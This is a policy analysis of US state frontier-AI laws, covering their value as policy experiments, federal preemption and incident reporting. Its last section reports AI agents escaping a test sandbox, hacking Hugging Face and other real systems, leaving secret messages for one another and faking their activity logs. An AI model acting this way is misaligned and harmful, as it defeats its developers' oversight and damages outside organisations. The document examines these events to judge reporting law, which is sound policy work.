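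The expectation of a federal law may have encouraged the copying, since a legislator who hopes to write the national template has reason to avoid extremes. A simpler explanation is that interest groups, donors and advocacy coalitions often draft model bills, supply the research and talking points, and push for adoption wherever they have political leverage. After Republicans won full control of Iowa's government in 2016, the state changed its public-sector union rules with a law that drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that circulates model legislation. The Iowa chapter of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian group, pressed legislators to pledge their support.

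Frontier AI legislation has its own network of lawmakers, civil society groups and companies. CSIS reports that key state lawmakers coordinated their bills, and that the same philanthropies funded some of the civil society groups involved. Anthropic wrote its proposed framework explicitly as a recommendation to legislators. Such networks ease the free-riding problem, because a finished draft reduces the work of going first. But an organization that wants its bill to become law looks for states where it can pass, which may not be the states that would make the most informative comparison.

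*The Perils of Experimentation* (Livermore, 2017) distinguishes "deliberative" information, about how well a policy works, from "political" information, about who will support or fight it. The bargaining over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act produced much political information, but deliberative information is harder to get from these bills because they are so similar.

### No untreated state

An experiment must compare cases that receive a treatment with similar cases that do not. Wiseman and Owen list six marks of a policy experiment: a hypothesis, policies that differ, control of other influences on the result, collection and analysis of data, a written record, and repetition with adjustments. A randomized trial is the "gold standard", but they also accept "tin-standard" experiments with vague hypotheses and uneven data.

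The AI laws produce reasonably good records, since companies must publish frameworks and agencies must write yearly summaries. But they provide little variation between cases and little control over other influences. Wiseman and Owen compare the states to a laboratory with fifty animals, no two of them alike. Frontier AI is closer to a laboratory with half a dozen animals that all get the drug on the same day, which leaves no untreated group for comparison.

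OpenAI trains the same models for California and Texas. If SB 53 leads it to add a test before release, the test protects Texans as much as Californians. Texans can also read any framework that a developer publishes to comply with California law. Texas therefore cannot serve as a control for measuring the law's effects. A table of AI incidents by state would show mostly where people use AI, not whether the law reduced incidents.

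Of the state laws, New York's comes closest to applying only within its own state. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the RAISE Act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, which may help it survive a constitutional challenge. In theory, a company could keep a model out of New York, which would provide a comparison case not covered by the act. But California's SB 53 has no such limit, so it would still cover the model.

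Opponents of state regulation object to the same fact on political grounds. Thierer argues that the laboratory ideal "does not work when just one or two large states" in effect set the standard for the whole country. Brandeis praised experiments that put only one state at risk, and Cai and Treisman note that local experiments that push burdens onto other places may do more harm than good. Democracy Journal's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* defends such spillovers as an old and partly healthy feature of American government, because they make people try policies they would not have chosen. That may be a good answer to the complaint about self-rule, but the experiment still lacks a comparison, because people who live under another state's law cannot serve as its control group.

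It would be hard to isolate the effect of state law by comparing the years before and after January 2026, because other influences on developers were also at work in 2026. CSIS reports that Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had. In June the White House set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to models. The European code covered many of the same topics throughout the year. If a developer tested its models more thoroughly in 2026 than in 2025, any of these could be the reason.

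Researchers could also test whether companies publish fuller reports for models just above the computing threshold than for models just below it. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI which, in May 2026, put three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. If one company consistently published fuller reports for its models above the threshold, that would be decent evidence that the law matters. But the estimates are uncertain, larger models probably call for fuller reports anyway, and a company that writes one good template will tend to use it for all its models.

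### What the remaining differences could show

New York nearly tested a different approach from California's. Its original bill would have covered developers that spent more than $100 million a year on computing, whatever their revenue, and would have barred some releases. The amendment that brought it into line with California was introduced in January 2026 and signed by March. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect".

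Even the original bill would not have provided a control group, because a company that held back a model to satisfy New York would probably have held it back everywhere. Researchers could still have learned whether officials could apply a standard of unreasonable risk and how often that standard delayed a release. The remaining differences are smaller, but some could still be informative.

California gives companies fifteen days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York will give them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe one has occurred. The same incident could then produce a report after three days and another after fifteen, which would make a good paired comparison. Officials with both reports could see how much the early one got wrong and whether it arrived in time to be useful.

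Comparing California's and New York's reporting deadlines will not show whether short deadlines make AI safer, because the same company will be subject to both. California's deadline will also lose much of its independent effect in 2027, since a developer that has already reported to New York will have little reason to delay reporting to California. A rise in the number of reports that year could mean more incidents, or only that New York's "reasonable belief" standard covers suspicions that California's "discovery" standard left out.

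California sends reports to a general emergency agency, while New York is creating a dedicated office in its financial regulator that can make rules and consider further reporting duties. Comparing how the two agencies handle the same incident could show whether specialists ask better questions, but it will be much harder to tell whether the office changes what companies do. If the office adds new duties every year, the rules may change too often to evaluate.

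SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks, and the RAISE Act does not. This difference may come closest to allowing a real comparison between states, because employment law usually depends on where a person works, while a model is the same everywhere. If one company's California staff raised concerns with officials and its New York staff did not, the protection might be the reason. But there will be few reports to compare, and the teams in the two states may do different work.

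Illinois's first audits, in 2028, should show whether enough qualified auditors exist, what they charge, and whether companies give them the access the law requires. The audits could also test companies' disclosures. If an auditor finds that a company skipped a test its framework had promised, that would show that at least one unaudited framework was unreliable. But the audits will not show whether auditing improves behavior, because there will be no unaudited large developers for comparison.

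**Start dates.** The duties take effect in January of 2026, 2027 and 2028, but this staggered introduction doesn't give economists the usual comparison group of places where the duties have yet to begin. A developer affected by Illinois's law in 2027 has been under California's since 2026, so each later date only adds to one national set of duties. The 2028 step is the easiest to study because it adds mainly audits. The 2027 step adds a shorter deadline, a new office, disclosure filings and higher penalties for repeat violations all at once.

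### What a trial without a control group can teach

Defenders of the state laws can reasonably reply that many useful questions about a law can be answered from a single case, without a control group. For example, the rogue AI hacks of 2026 fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and that gap was clear without comparing California to a state that had no such law. Similarly, if several companies misread the same question on an incident form, the form needs rewriting.

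Wiseman and Owen's broad definition of an experiment allows for this. They also describe adaptive management, a school of thought that treats every policy as provisional and asks officials to monitor results and keep adjusting. California's yearly review of its definitions fits that pattern. But they warn against calling every attempt at something new an experiment. The Scholars Strategy Network goes further, saying that state governments are more often "factories of replication" than laboratories.

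The reply works best for evidence on workability and cost, because staff hours, auditors' bills and late reports are visible without a comparison. But large developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so their total spending overstates what the law costs them. And a duty that a company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford might still overwhelm a start-up, which matters if Congress plans to cover smaller firms.

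The reply is partly right about evidence on incidents. One well-documented report proves that a kind of event can happen, which may be all a legislator needs to know before writing a rule, but it does not show how often such events happen. A rise from four reports one year to ten the next could reflect more dangerous models, better monitoring or better compliance, and nobody can tell which without a stable definition of an incident and an independent count.

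The lack of a comparison most weakens the evidence on developer practice. A framework that improved in 2026 might have improved without the state laws, given the European code, federal testing agreements and alarming new capabilities. Individual cases can still provide direct evidence of an effect, such as when a company states in a published justification or internal emails that it kept a costly test because dropping it would have broken the law. But most changes will come with no such explanation, and companies have reasons to present what the law required as voluntary.

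The reply hardly helps on safety, but a control group would hardly help either. Suppose again that a law cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. To detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need roughly 2,300 years of observation with the law and another 2,300 without it. Critics who fault the state laws for not measuring this effect are asking for something no state or federal experiment could provide. A better design would have to measure more frequent events, such as broken promises, missed tests and near misses.

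### A design that would teach more

Governments know how to run better policy trials. Cai and Treisman cite a 2003 survey that found well over 100 pilot schemes in Britain in the previous five years. The government tested payments for staying in school in 15 areas and advisers for single parents in eight, and chose the sites partly to provide proper controls. Wiseman and Owen describe how the US Department of Agriculture built research stations in rural areas to test soil conservation methods, adapted the methods by region, and measured the results. Its programs eventually led to hundreds of scientific papers.

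Those trials assigned places to treatment, but a trial of frontier AI rules would have to assign companies or models, because location would not separate the treated from the untreated. Illinois, for example, could have phased in its audits in random order. If there were eight large developers, four would begin audits in 2028 and four in 2029. Auditors of the second group would examine files from both years, which would show how those companies had behaved in a year without an audit.

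Such a small trial could detect only a large effect. Four companies can be chosen from eight in 70 ways, so if audits did nothing, all four audited companies would still come out ahead of all four others by chance one time in 70, which is rare enough to be persuasive. With six companies in two groups of three, it would happen one time in 20, and with five companies, one time in ten. Companies in the second group might also behave better because they knew auditors would read their files later, which would make audits look less effective than they are.

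Inspecting individual reports would give a larger sample. Suppose developers publish forty transparency reports in a year, and the state then draws twenty at random and checks them against the companies' internal records. If five of the forty contained a material falsehood, the inspectors would miss all five only about 2 percent of the time. Since no company would know in advance which reports the state would pick, the results would fairly indicate how far readers can trust the rest, and the check would cost less than inspecting all forty.

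A common incident form would help even without a lottery. One event may produce a report in each of the three states, and because the yearly summaries will be anonymous, readers won't be able to tell which reports describe the same event. If California counted seven incidents, New York nine and Illinois eight, the real total could be anything from nine to 24. A shared reference number for each event would solve this. The form should also record when the event began, when the company noticed it and when it reported it, and let companies add near misses that no state requires them to report.

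The states could also decide in advance what would count as failure. They might agree, for instance, that the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow if outside researchers document three serious AI incidents in a year that no developer had to report. Otherwise, supporters can take few reported incidents as proof of safety, and opponents can take them as proof that the law is pointless. 2027 could still serve as a baseline year for the audits if officials settled their measures before it began.

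The Federation of American Scientists' *Policy Experiment Stations to Accelerate State and Local Government Innovation* says that state and local governments generally lack the technical capacity for rigorous evaluation. Wiseman and Owen see a natural role for federal agencies, which have more money and can coordinate trials across state lines, but they also advise people who want to run experiments to work with whichever government is willing to try. The three states could adopt a common form and shared measures without federal help.

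Random delay is harder to persuade legislators to accept. A legislature that believes audits prevent disasters will not want to exempt half the industry for a year, and Wiseman and Owen note that officials struggle to keep any group untreated once a policy seems to be working. A lottery is easiest to defend when there are too few qualified auditors to examine every company at once, as may well be the case in 2028.

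## The case for a national rule without waiting for state results

Better-designed state trials would take years, and two groups say Congress should not wait for them. The Trump administration and its allies want a single light national rule that would override state laws. Some safety advocates want a national rule much stronger than any state has enacted, because they think disclosure alone is too weak to be worth years of testing.

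### One light rule for the whole country

Opponents of state AI laws first tried to stop them without writing a federal law to replace them. In mid-2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate voted it down 99 to 1. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, counts at least two failed attempts at a moratorium, including one that would have withheld some federal money from states that enforced their AI laws. The vote does not show that senators oppose all preemption. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, supports a uniform federal standard, notes Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026).

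President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives three objections to state regulation. The first is that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The second is that some state laws, such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, may force models to give false answers. The third is that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The second objection does not apply to the frontier laws, which do not prescribe a model's answers, but the other two could.

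The compliance argument is strongest as a warning about the future. Each new statute brings its own definitions, deadlines and forms. Large companies can pay lawyers to track them more easily than small ones can, so a patchwork of state laws may protect the firms that already lead. Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, likes SB 53's modest scope, but its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the rules will become much harder to follow if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions of a frontier model.

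The interstate commerce argument can be made on legal or policy grounds. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts read Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce as an implied limit on the states. One of the doctrine's tests voids a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is too heavy for its local benefit. The policy argument doesn't depend on courts accepting the legal one. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, says states should not regulate AI development at all. It calls development "inherently interstate" and cites its implications for foreign policy and national security.

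Rivalry with China makes a national rule more urgent. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports a single standard for economic and geopolitical reasons. A state emergency agency also has no intelligence service to help it judge a report about weapons or espionage, and no control over exports. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government used an export control directive to block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who are not US citizens. If frontier models are strategic assets, the national government has a good case for deciding what developers must do and who may see their secrets.

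This case is more persuasive against SB 1047's shutdown duty than against SB 53. A disclosure law could hurt the United States in a race only if it slowed developers or gave rivals useful information. SB 53 requires no approval before release, and developers may redact trade secrets and security details.

The larger weakness is that if Congress followed the White House's recommendations as written, it would remove the state disclosure duties without a federal replacement. The recommendations include no duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident. They ask Congress to make sure that national security agencies can understand frontier models, partly by consulting developers, and not to create a new federal rulemaking body.

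It is also hard to tell which laws the recommendations would displace. They target laws that impose "undue burdens", a phrase that Just Security traces to the dormant Commerce Clause and says has no established meaning in federal preemption law. SB 53 would probably fall under the separate bar on regulating AI development more easily than under the burden test, although the recommendations don't name it.

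### What the litigation task force has done

The December order assigned tasks to several agencies, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. In late November 2026, the frontier laws were still intact despite the campaign.

| Step in the order | Deadline | What happened | Bearing on the frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department sets up an AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January | Could challenge them in court |
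| Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in late June | Could put California, New York and Illinois at risk of losing some broadband money |
| Federal Communications Commission considers a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Still waiting for the list in late June | Could displace conflicting state disclosure duties |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues a policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July | Little, because it concerns laws that alter a model's truthful outputs |
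| White House advisers recommend legislation | None | Published on 20 March | Would bar states from regulating AI development |

The task force appears not to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The administration's one prominent court fight is over the Colorado AI Act, which Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. That same day, the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later. WLF counts this as the task force's first victory, but the department never clearly credited the task force. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says that the department's press statement did not mention the task force and that its complaint did not mention effects on other states. The department did not immediately respond when Axios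 asked whether the suit was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

The arguments in the Colorado case would be hard to apply to a frontier AI law. According to the Justice Department, Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. SB 53 has no such provisions. Challengers would more likely argue that it forces companies to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, or burdens interstate commerce.

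A separate case, xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, will test the argument about forced speech. The law makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) reports that a district court refused to block the law and that xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* said a decision was expected later in 2026. A ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53's publication requirements, though perhaps not its requirement to report incidents confidentially.

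Federal pressure can end a state trial without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had decided the suits over it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. As a result, nobody will learn whether the original requirements worked.

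Elsewhere the pressure has had less effect. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that states were passing more AI laws six months after the order, though narrower ones than they had first attempted. Broad preemption needs an act of Congress. Jung, who favors federal authority, explains that litigation is limited because each suit reaches only one law, which the challenger must prove unconstitutional.

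### What compliance costs

The case for a national rule relies heavily on the cost of complying with different state laws, but there is very little evidence of how large that cost is. The executive order says a patchwork makes compliance harder, but neither it nor the White House recommendations give a figure. Reason Foundation warns about divergent definitions but doesn't measure their cost either. There seems to be no public account of what any developer has spent on SB 53, let alone what a second or third state law added.

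The laws' large frontier developers have revenue above $500 million, so even a compliance bill of $5 million a year would take less than 1 percent of it. A start-up whose models stay below 10^26 operations has no duties under these laws. One that exceeds that limit but stays below the revenue threshold has only the lighter duties, which carry no fine. The order's concern for start-ups therefore applies much more to broad laws on hiring or lending software than to the frontier laws.

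Reason Foundation objects that SB 53 makes large developers file quarterly summaries of internal risk even when nothing has changed, which could make real warnings harder to spot among routine paperwork. Safety staff who write reports for officials also have less time to test models.

Any estimate would have to separate the cost of the duties from the cost of differences between states. Suppose a developer spends $3 million a year to comply with California's SB 53, and New York's and Illinois's versions add $200,000 each before audits begin. A federal law that copied SB 53 and replaced all three would save the developer about $400,000, since it would still have to do the work that California requires. The developer would save the other $3 million only if Congress abolished the duties themselves. Critics of the patchwork of state laws often mean the smaller saving, while the White House recommendations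 would produce something closer to the larger one.

### The states' answer

Defenders of the state laws reply that the rules for frontier models hardly differ from state to state. California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet the ordinary deadline in all three. Illinois's audit requirement will add a real burden, but only from 2028.

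The history of New York's law weakens the charge that states are creating a patchwork of rules. Reason Foundation used the state's original bill, with its separate tests for training costs, to show how far states were drifting apart, but New York then dropped those tests. In October 2025, before Governor Hochul signed the bill, MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, said she might align it with SB 53 and that doing so would help answer the patchwork charge. Reason Foundation's other example, a Michigan bill that defines developers by their spending, is not close to passing, according to CSIS.

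However, nothing obliges the states to stay aligned. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) wrote in *The State of State AI Law* that divergent bills could produce the patchwork that supporters of the moratorium feared, while convergent ones could lay the groundwork for a common standard. California is already considering stronger rules. Congress could resolve the remaining differences by setting a common form and deadline, without forbidding state laws.

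The states also object on principle. Governor Newsom's spokesperson, quoted in the Daily Herald, called protecting residents and consumers "a core state responsibility". EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has authority to preempt state law. Even Anthropic, which the frontier laws regulate, wants any preemption "construed narrowly", according to Jung.

A national rule need not end the state trials. Congress could set a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids them to go further. The White House recommendations would amount to a ceiling on the regulation of AI development. A bipartisan House draft, described in June in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), has since moved toward a floor. Illinois could still try out its audits under a floor. A ceiling would make the rules uniform across the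 country, but no state could then test stricter ones and show that the national rules were too weak.

### Why safety advocates do not want to wait

ARI, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step for a state but rejects it as a national standard. It objects that Congress would be copying a law with four parts missing.

Without verification requirements in California's law, ARI says, officials will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether companies keep their promises. ARI expects them to catch only fairly egregious cases. It also says the law sets no adequate standard for the promises themselves. By its reading, a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant, and could drop a commitment simply by publishing a new policy. This slightly overstates the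 law's weakness, since a framework must cover ten topics and a developer has to justify material changes, but the state cannot reject a framework for being too weak. ARI wanted the duties in New York's original bill, which required reasonable safeguards and barred unreasonably risky releases. It also wants federal agencies to be able to turn the best industry practices into binding standards.

ARI's next objection is that SB 53 would be hard to update as a federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and can fix a bad definition, whereas Congress may take years to amend a law even when most members agree on the change. This is a central problem for treating states as laboratories, because the same text could work in California but fail as federal law. ARI would let a federal agency adjust which developers, incidents and framework topics the law covers.

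A definition based on a fixed computing threshold can quickly become outdated. Reason Foundation says algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, halving the computing needed for the same performance. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 1.25 × 10^25 in four years, an eighth of the threshold. A developer could then train an equally capable model without being covered by the law.

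Finally, SB 53 has no provision for emergency response. ARI notes that if a company finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 itself does not require it to reduce that risk. The company would have to act only if its own framework committed it to doing so. ARI argues that a federal law should give government experts the legal power to respond.

ARI and the White House both want a national rule soon, but they want nearly opposite ones. ARI's version depends on an agency that can set and revise standards, while the White House asks Congress not to create a new agency. If Congress passed a light rule that no agency could change, ARI's worry about updating would apply in full.

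### The argument from speed

Even a well-drafted disclosure law may produce evidence too late. Suppose a reportable incident happened on 1 February 2026 and the developer noticed it at once. Cal OES would have received the report by 16 February, but the first yearly summary is not due until January 2027, more than ten months later. That summary would include the incident only in anonymized form. If Congress then took a year to pass a law and gave companies six months to comply, the new rule would take effect in July 2028. The models in use by then could be several generations newer than the one that caused the incident.

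The administration's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model suggests that governments move much faster when a single event alarms them. CSIS reports that the restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 led the White House to consider government review of models before release, though by June it had settled on the voluntary scheme. Officials acted without a yearly count of incidents, but their speed doesn't show that they chose the right rule.

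Some evidence arrives sooner. Developers publish transparency reports and revised frameworks throughout the year, and Cal OES may pass an individual incident report to federal officials without waiting for the yearly summary. The argument that state results take too long is therefore strongest for the public incident totals and Illinois's audits.

Fast progress alone does not justify acting at once. In the earlier example, with a one in four chance of $60 billion in losses, perfectly reliable disclosures made waiting much cheaper than immediately passing a strict rule that costs $10 billion. Waiting costs more if some of the losses come before the disclosures, and if about half do, it costs as much as passing the rule immediately. Someone who expects catastrophe within two years should therefore be much less willing to wait for state results than someone who expects the danger to build over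 twenty.

ARI warns that the standard-setting and verification it proposes may also be too slow for such a fast-moving field, so it wants emergency powers as well.

### How early rules fail

A rule written before evidence is available can cover the wrong models. Phillips-Robins and Singer report the criticism that SB 1047's rigid computing threshold could become obsolete, covering routine development but not smaller models that reached dangerous capabilities more efficiently. In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, Newsom similarly warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

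New York nearly made a more specific mistake. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of larger ones. CSIS thinks legislators probably added the term because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. But another technique could also produce a small, powerful model, which the bill would not have covered. Legislators removed the term before the law took effect, which is easier for a state than for Congress.

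Early regulatory choices also tend to persist. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden, according to CSIS. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but most state frontier bills still use its threshold. A federal statute would probably be even harder to change.

These examples are a good reason to let an agency revise the details of a federal law, but a weaker reason to have no federal law, because SB 53 also uses a fixed threshold and a disclosure rule can also miss dangerous models. Acting early is riskiest when a detailed federal rule also stops states from trying anything else.

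### Where the camps disagree about the facts

Much of this dispute is about values, such as how much risk to accept and how much power states should have, but three disagreements are about facts.

The camps differ on whether incident reports capture the events that matter. If they do, supporters of SB 53 can say they built a useful warning system. If serious events fall outside the definition or companies fail to report them, ARI has a better case for stronger rules, and the administration can argue that the reports are paperwork with little benefit. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the attorney general's office, alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A good test of the state's reporting system is whether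 it would have brought such events to light.

They also disagree about how reliable companies' published documents are. A light national disclosure rule makes sense if frameworks are specific and companies follow them. If the documents are vague, or companies rewrite them whenever a promise becomes inconvenient, Congress will learn little from years of collecting them. Reason Foundation, although it supports SB 53, says that reports reduced to formal checklists could lead legislators to adopt heavier regulation.

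Waiting for state results makes sense only if Congress will use them, and the remaining disagreement is over whether it will. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the 2026 midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Congress might draw on the states' results when it writes that standard, or it might settle the terms through bargaining before most of those results exist.

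## Do the incident reports capture the events that matter?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It was one of the first publicly known cases of frontier models attacking another company on their own. California's SB 53 had required reports of critical safety incidents for half a year, but state officials concluded that the requirement did not apply. The break-in is the best test so far of whether the government can learn what AI systems are doing through SB 53.

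### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and placed the models in an environment meant to be cut off from the open internet. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke into it to look for them.

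*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 700 agents (copies of the models, each working without supervision) took part in the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI published its account on 21 July.

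Fifteen state attorneys general then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Their letter, dated 3 August and published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), says OpenAI did not know its models had escaped until Hugging Face had found the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. They told the company to preserve its records on eleven subjects, including any earlier intrusions, and asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show it was able to do so safely.

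None of the fifteen states has a frontier AI law, and their attorneys general relied on ordinary consumer-protection and privacy statutes to demand that OpenAI keep its evidence. Cal OES, the emergency agency that receives California's incident reports, has less legal authority. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that SB 53 does not let Cal OES require a technical investigation or even a follow-up report.

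### The four categories, one by one

The legislature's aims are a fair standard for judging the definition of a critical safety incident. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis of SB 53, incident reporting would ensure that "severe or high-risk events are tracked". The break-in was a high-risk event, but it fits badly into the four categories in the enacted text.

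**Theft of or tampering with model weights** is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nothing public suggests that anyone took OpenAI's weights, and nobody was hurt.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.** The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are kinds of conduct the law lists. But the law also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the known harm at Hugging Face was far below either threshold.

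**Loss of control.** This describes the event almost perfectly, but a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

A model's deception of its developer can count as an incident even if no one is injured. The deception must be used to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and show materially increased catastrophic risk.

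The break-in arguably met all three conditions. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate, published a report in late August. According to Mission Local, it described agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their own activity logs, a clear case of deceiving whoever reads them.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests when it says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. The company could reply that a hacking test with the filters off prompts a model to get around controls of every kind, and the statute doesn't settle whether such a test is excluded.

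The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is even vaguer. The developer has to judge whether it is met, and LawAI says a developer cannot do so with confidence, even when its models have just carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. Such an attack might seem to meet the requirement, because the law lists it as one of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

Cal OES took the narrower view. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the agency, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. As reported, neither of them discussed deception. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

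The deception category is easy to overlook. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's briefing for that hearing says developers must report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages, but omits deception, the one category that requires no injury. If the legislature's own staff can miss it, a company's lawyers could easily decide that it doesn't apply.

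It is also unclear whether the law covered the model at all. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July, and a more capable internal model. LawAI says public data does not confirm whether the internal model, which was mainly responsible, took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it took fewer, it was not a frontier model under SB 53, and OpenAI would have had no duty to report what the model did, even if people had died.

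### Other events that fell outside the law

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru, an Anthropic policy manager, described the results at the August hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). In three cases, a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of real organizations, which they treated as part of the exercise.

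These three cases fall outside SB 53 more clearly than the attack on Hugging Face does. Guru reported no injuries and said no customer data was affected. A model that thinks it is doing the exercise it was given isn't deceiving its developer, so the deception category doesn't apply either.

Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. It judged the incidents serious and said its models "took harmful actions against real systems over long trajectories", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. A developer can therefore publicly call an event serious and still have no duty to report it to California.

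Incidents also occur outside the developers' own laboratories. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testers, one of them the UK's AI Security Institute, found OpenAI and Anthropic models trying to compromise outside systems in July, sometimes successfully. SB 53's reporting duty would apply even if somebody else was running the model, since it covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models. But the incident would still have to meet the same injury requirements.

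A more worrying gap is that SB 53 doesn't require developers to report failed attempts to create bioweapons with AI, because such attempts do no harm. The law treats expert-level help with these weapons as a route to catastrophe, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, referred in a September order to several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create them. A developer that discovered a failed attempt would have to tell an authority within 24 hours only if the event already counted as a critical safety incident and posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

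### How the public found out

Most of what the public knows about these events came from the victims, companies that chose to speak, and outside researchers and reporters.

OpenAI disclosed a good deal. The day before it published its account of the Hugging Face attack, it said it had paused a different unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. In September it disclosed six more cases, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. It also gave access to METR and Redwood Research, whose report went well beyond what SB 53 requires in an incident report.

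But OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, which officials would want to know when deciding whether to regulate it.

Other people then found events that OpenAI had not announced. Reuters linked the company to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Researchers found that its agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Fortune (2026) concluded that rogue behavior was more widespread than people had believed. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI replied that it had regarded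 the wiki edits as similar to misbehavior it had already described, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such incidents.

California had enacted a reporting standard the year before, but it didn't cover the events that OpenAI was unsure how to report. No one knows how many similar events other companies have not disclosed.

### What Cal OES has received

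There is no public count of the incident reports Cal OES has received. The agency's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a confidential portal where developers and the public can submit reports, but lists no totals.

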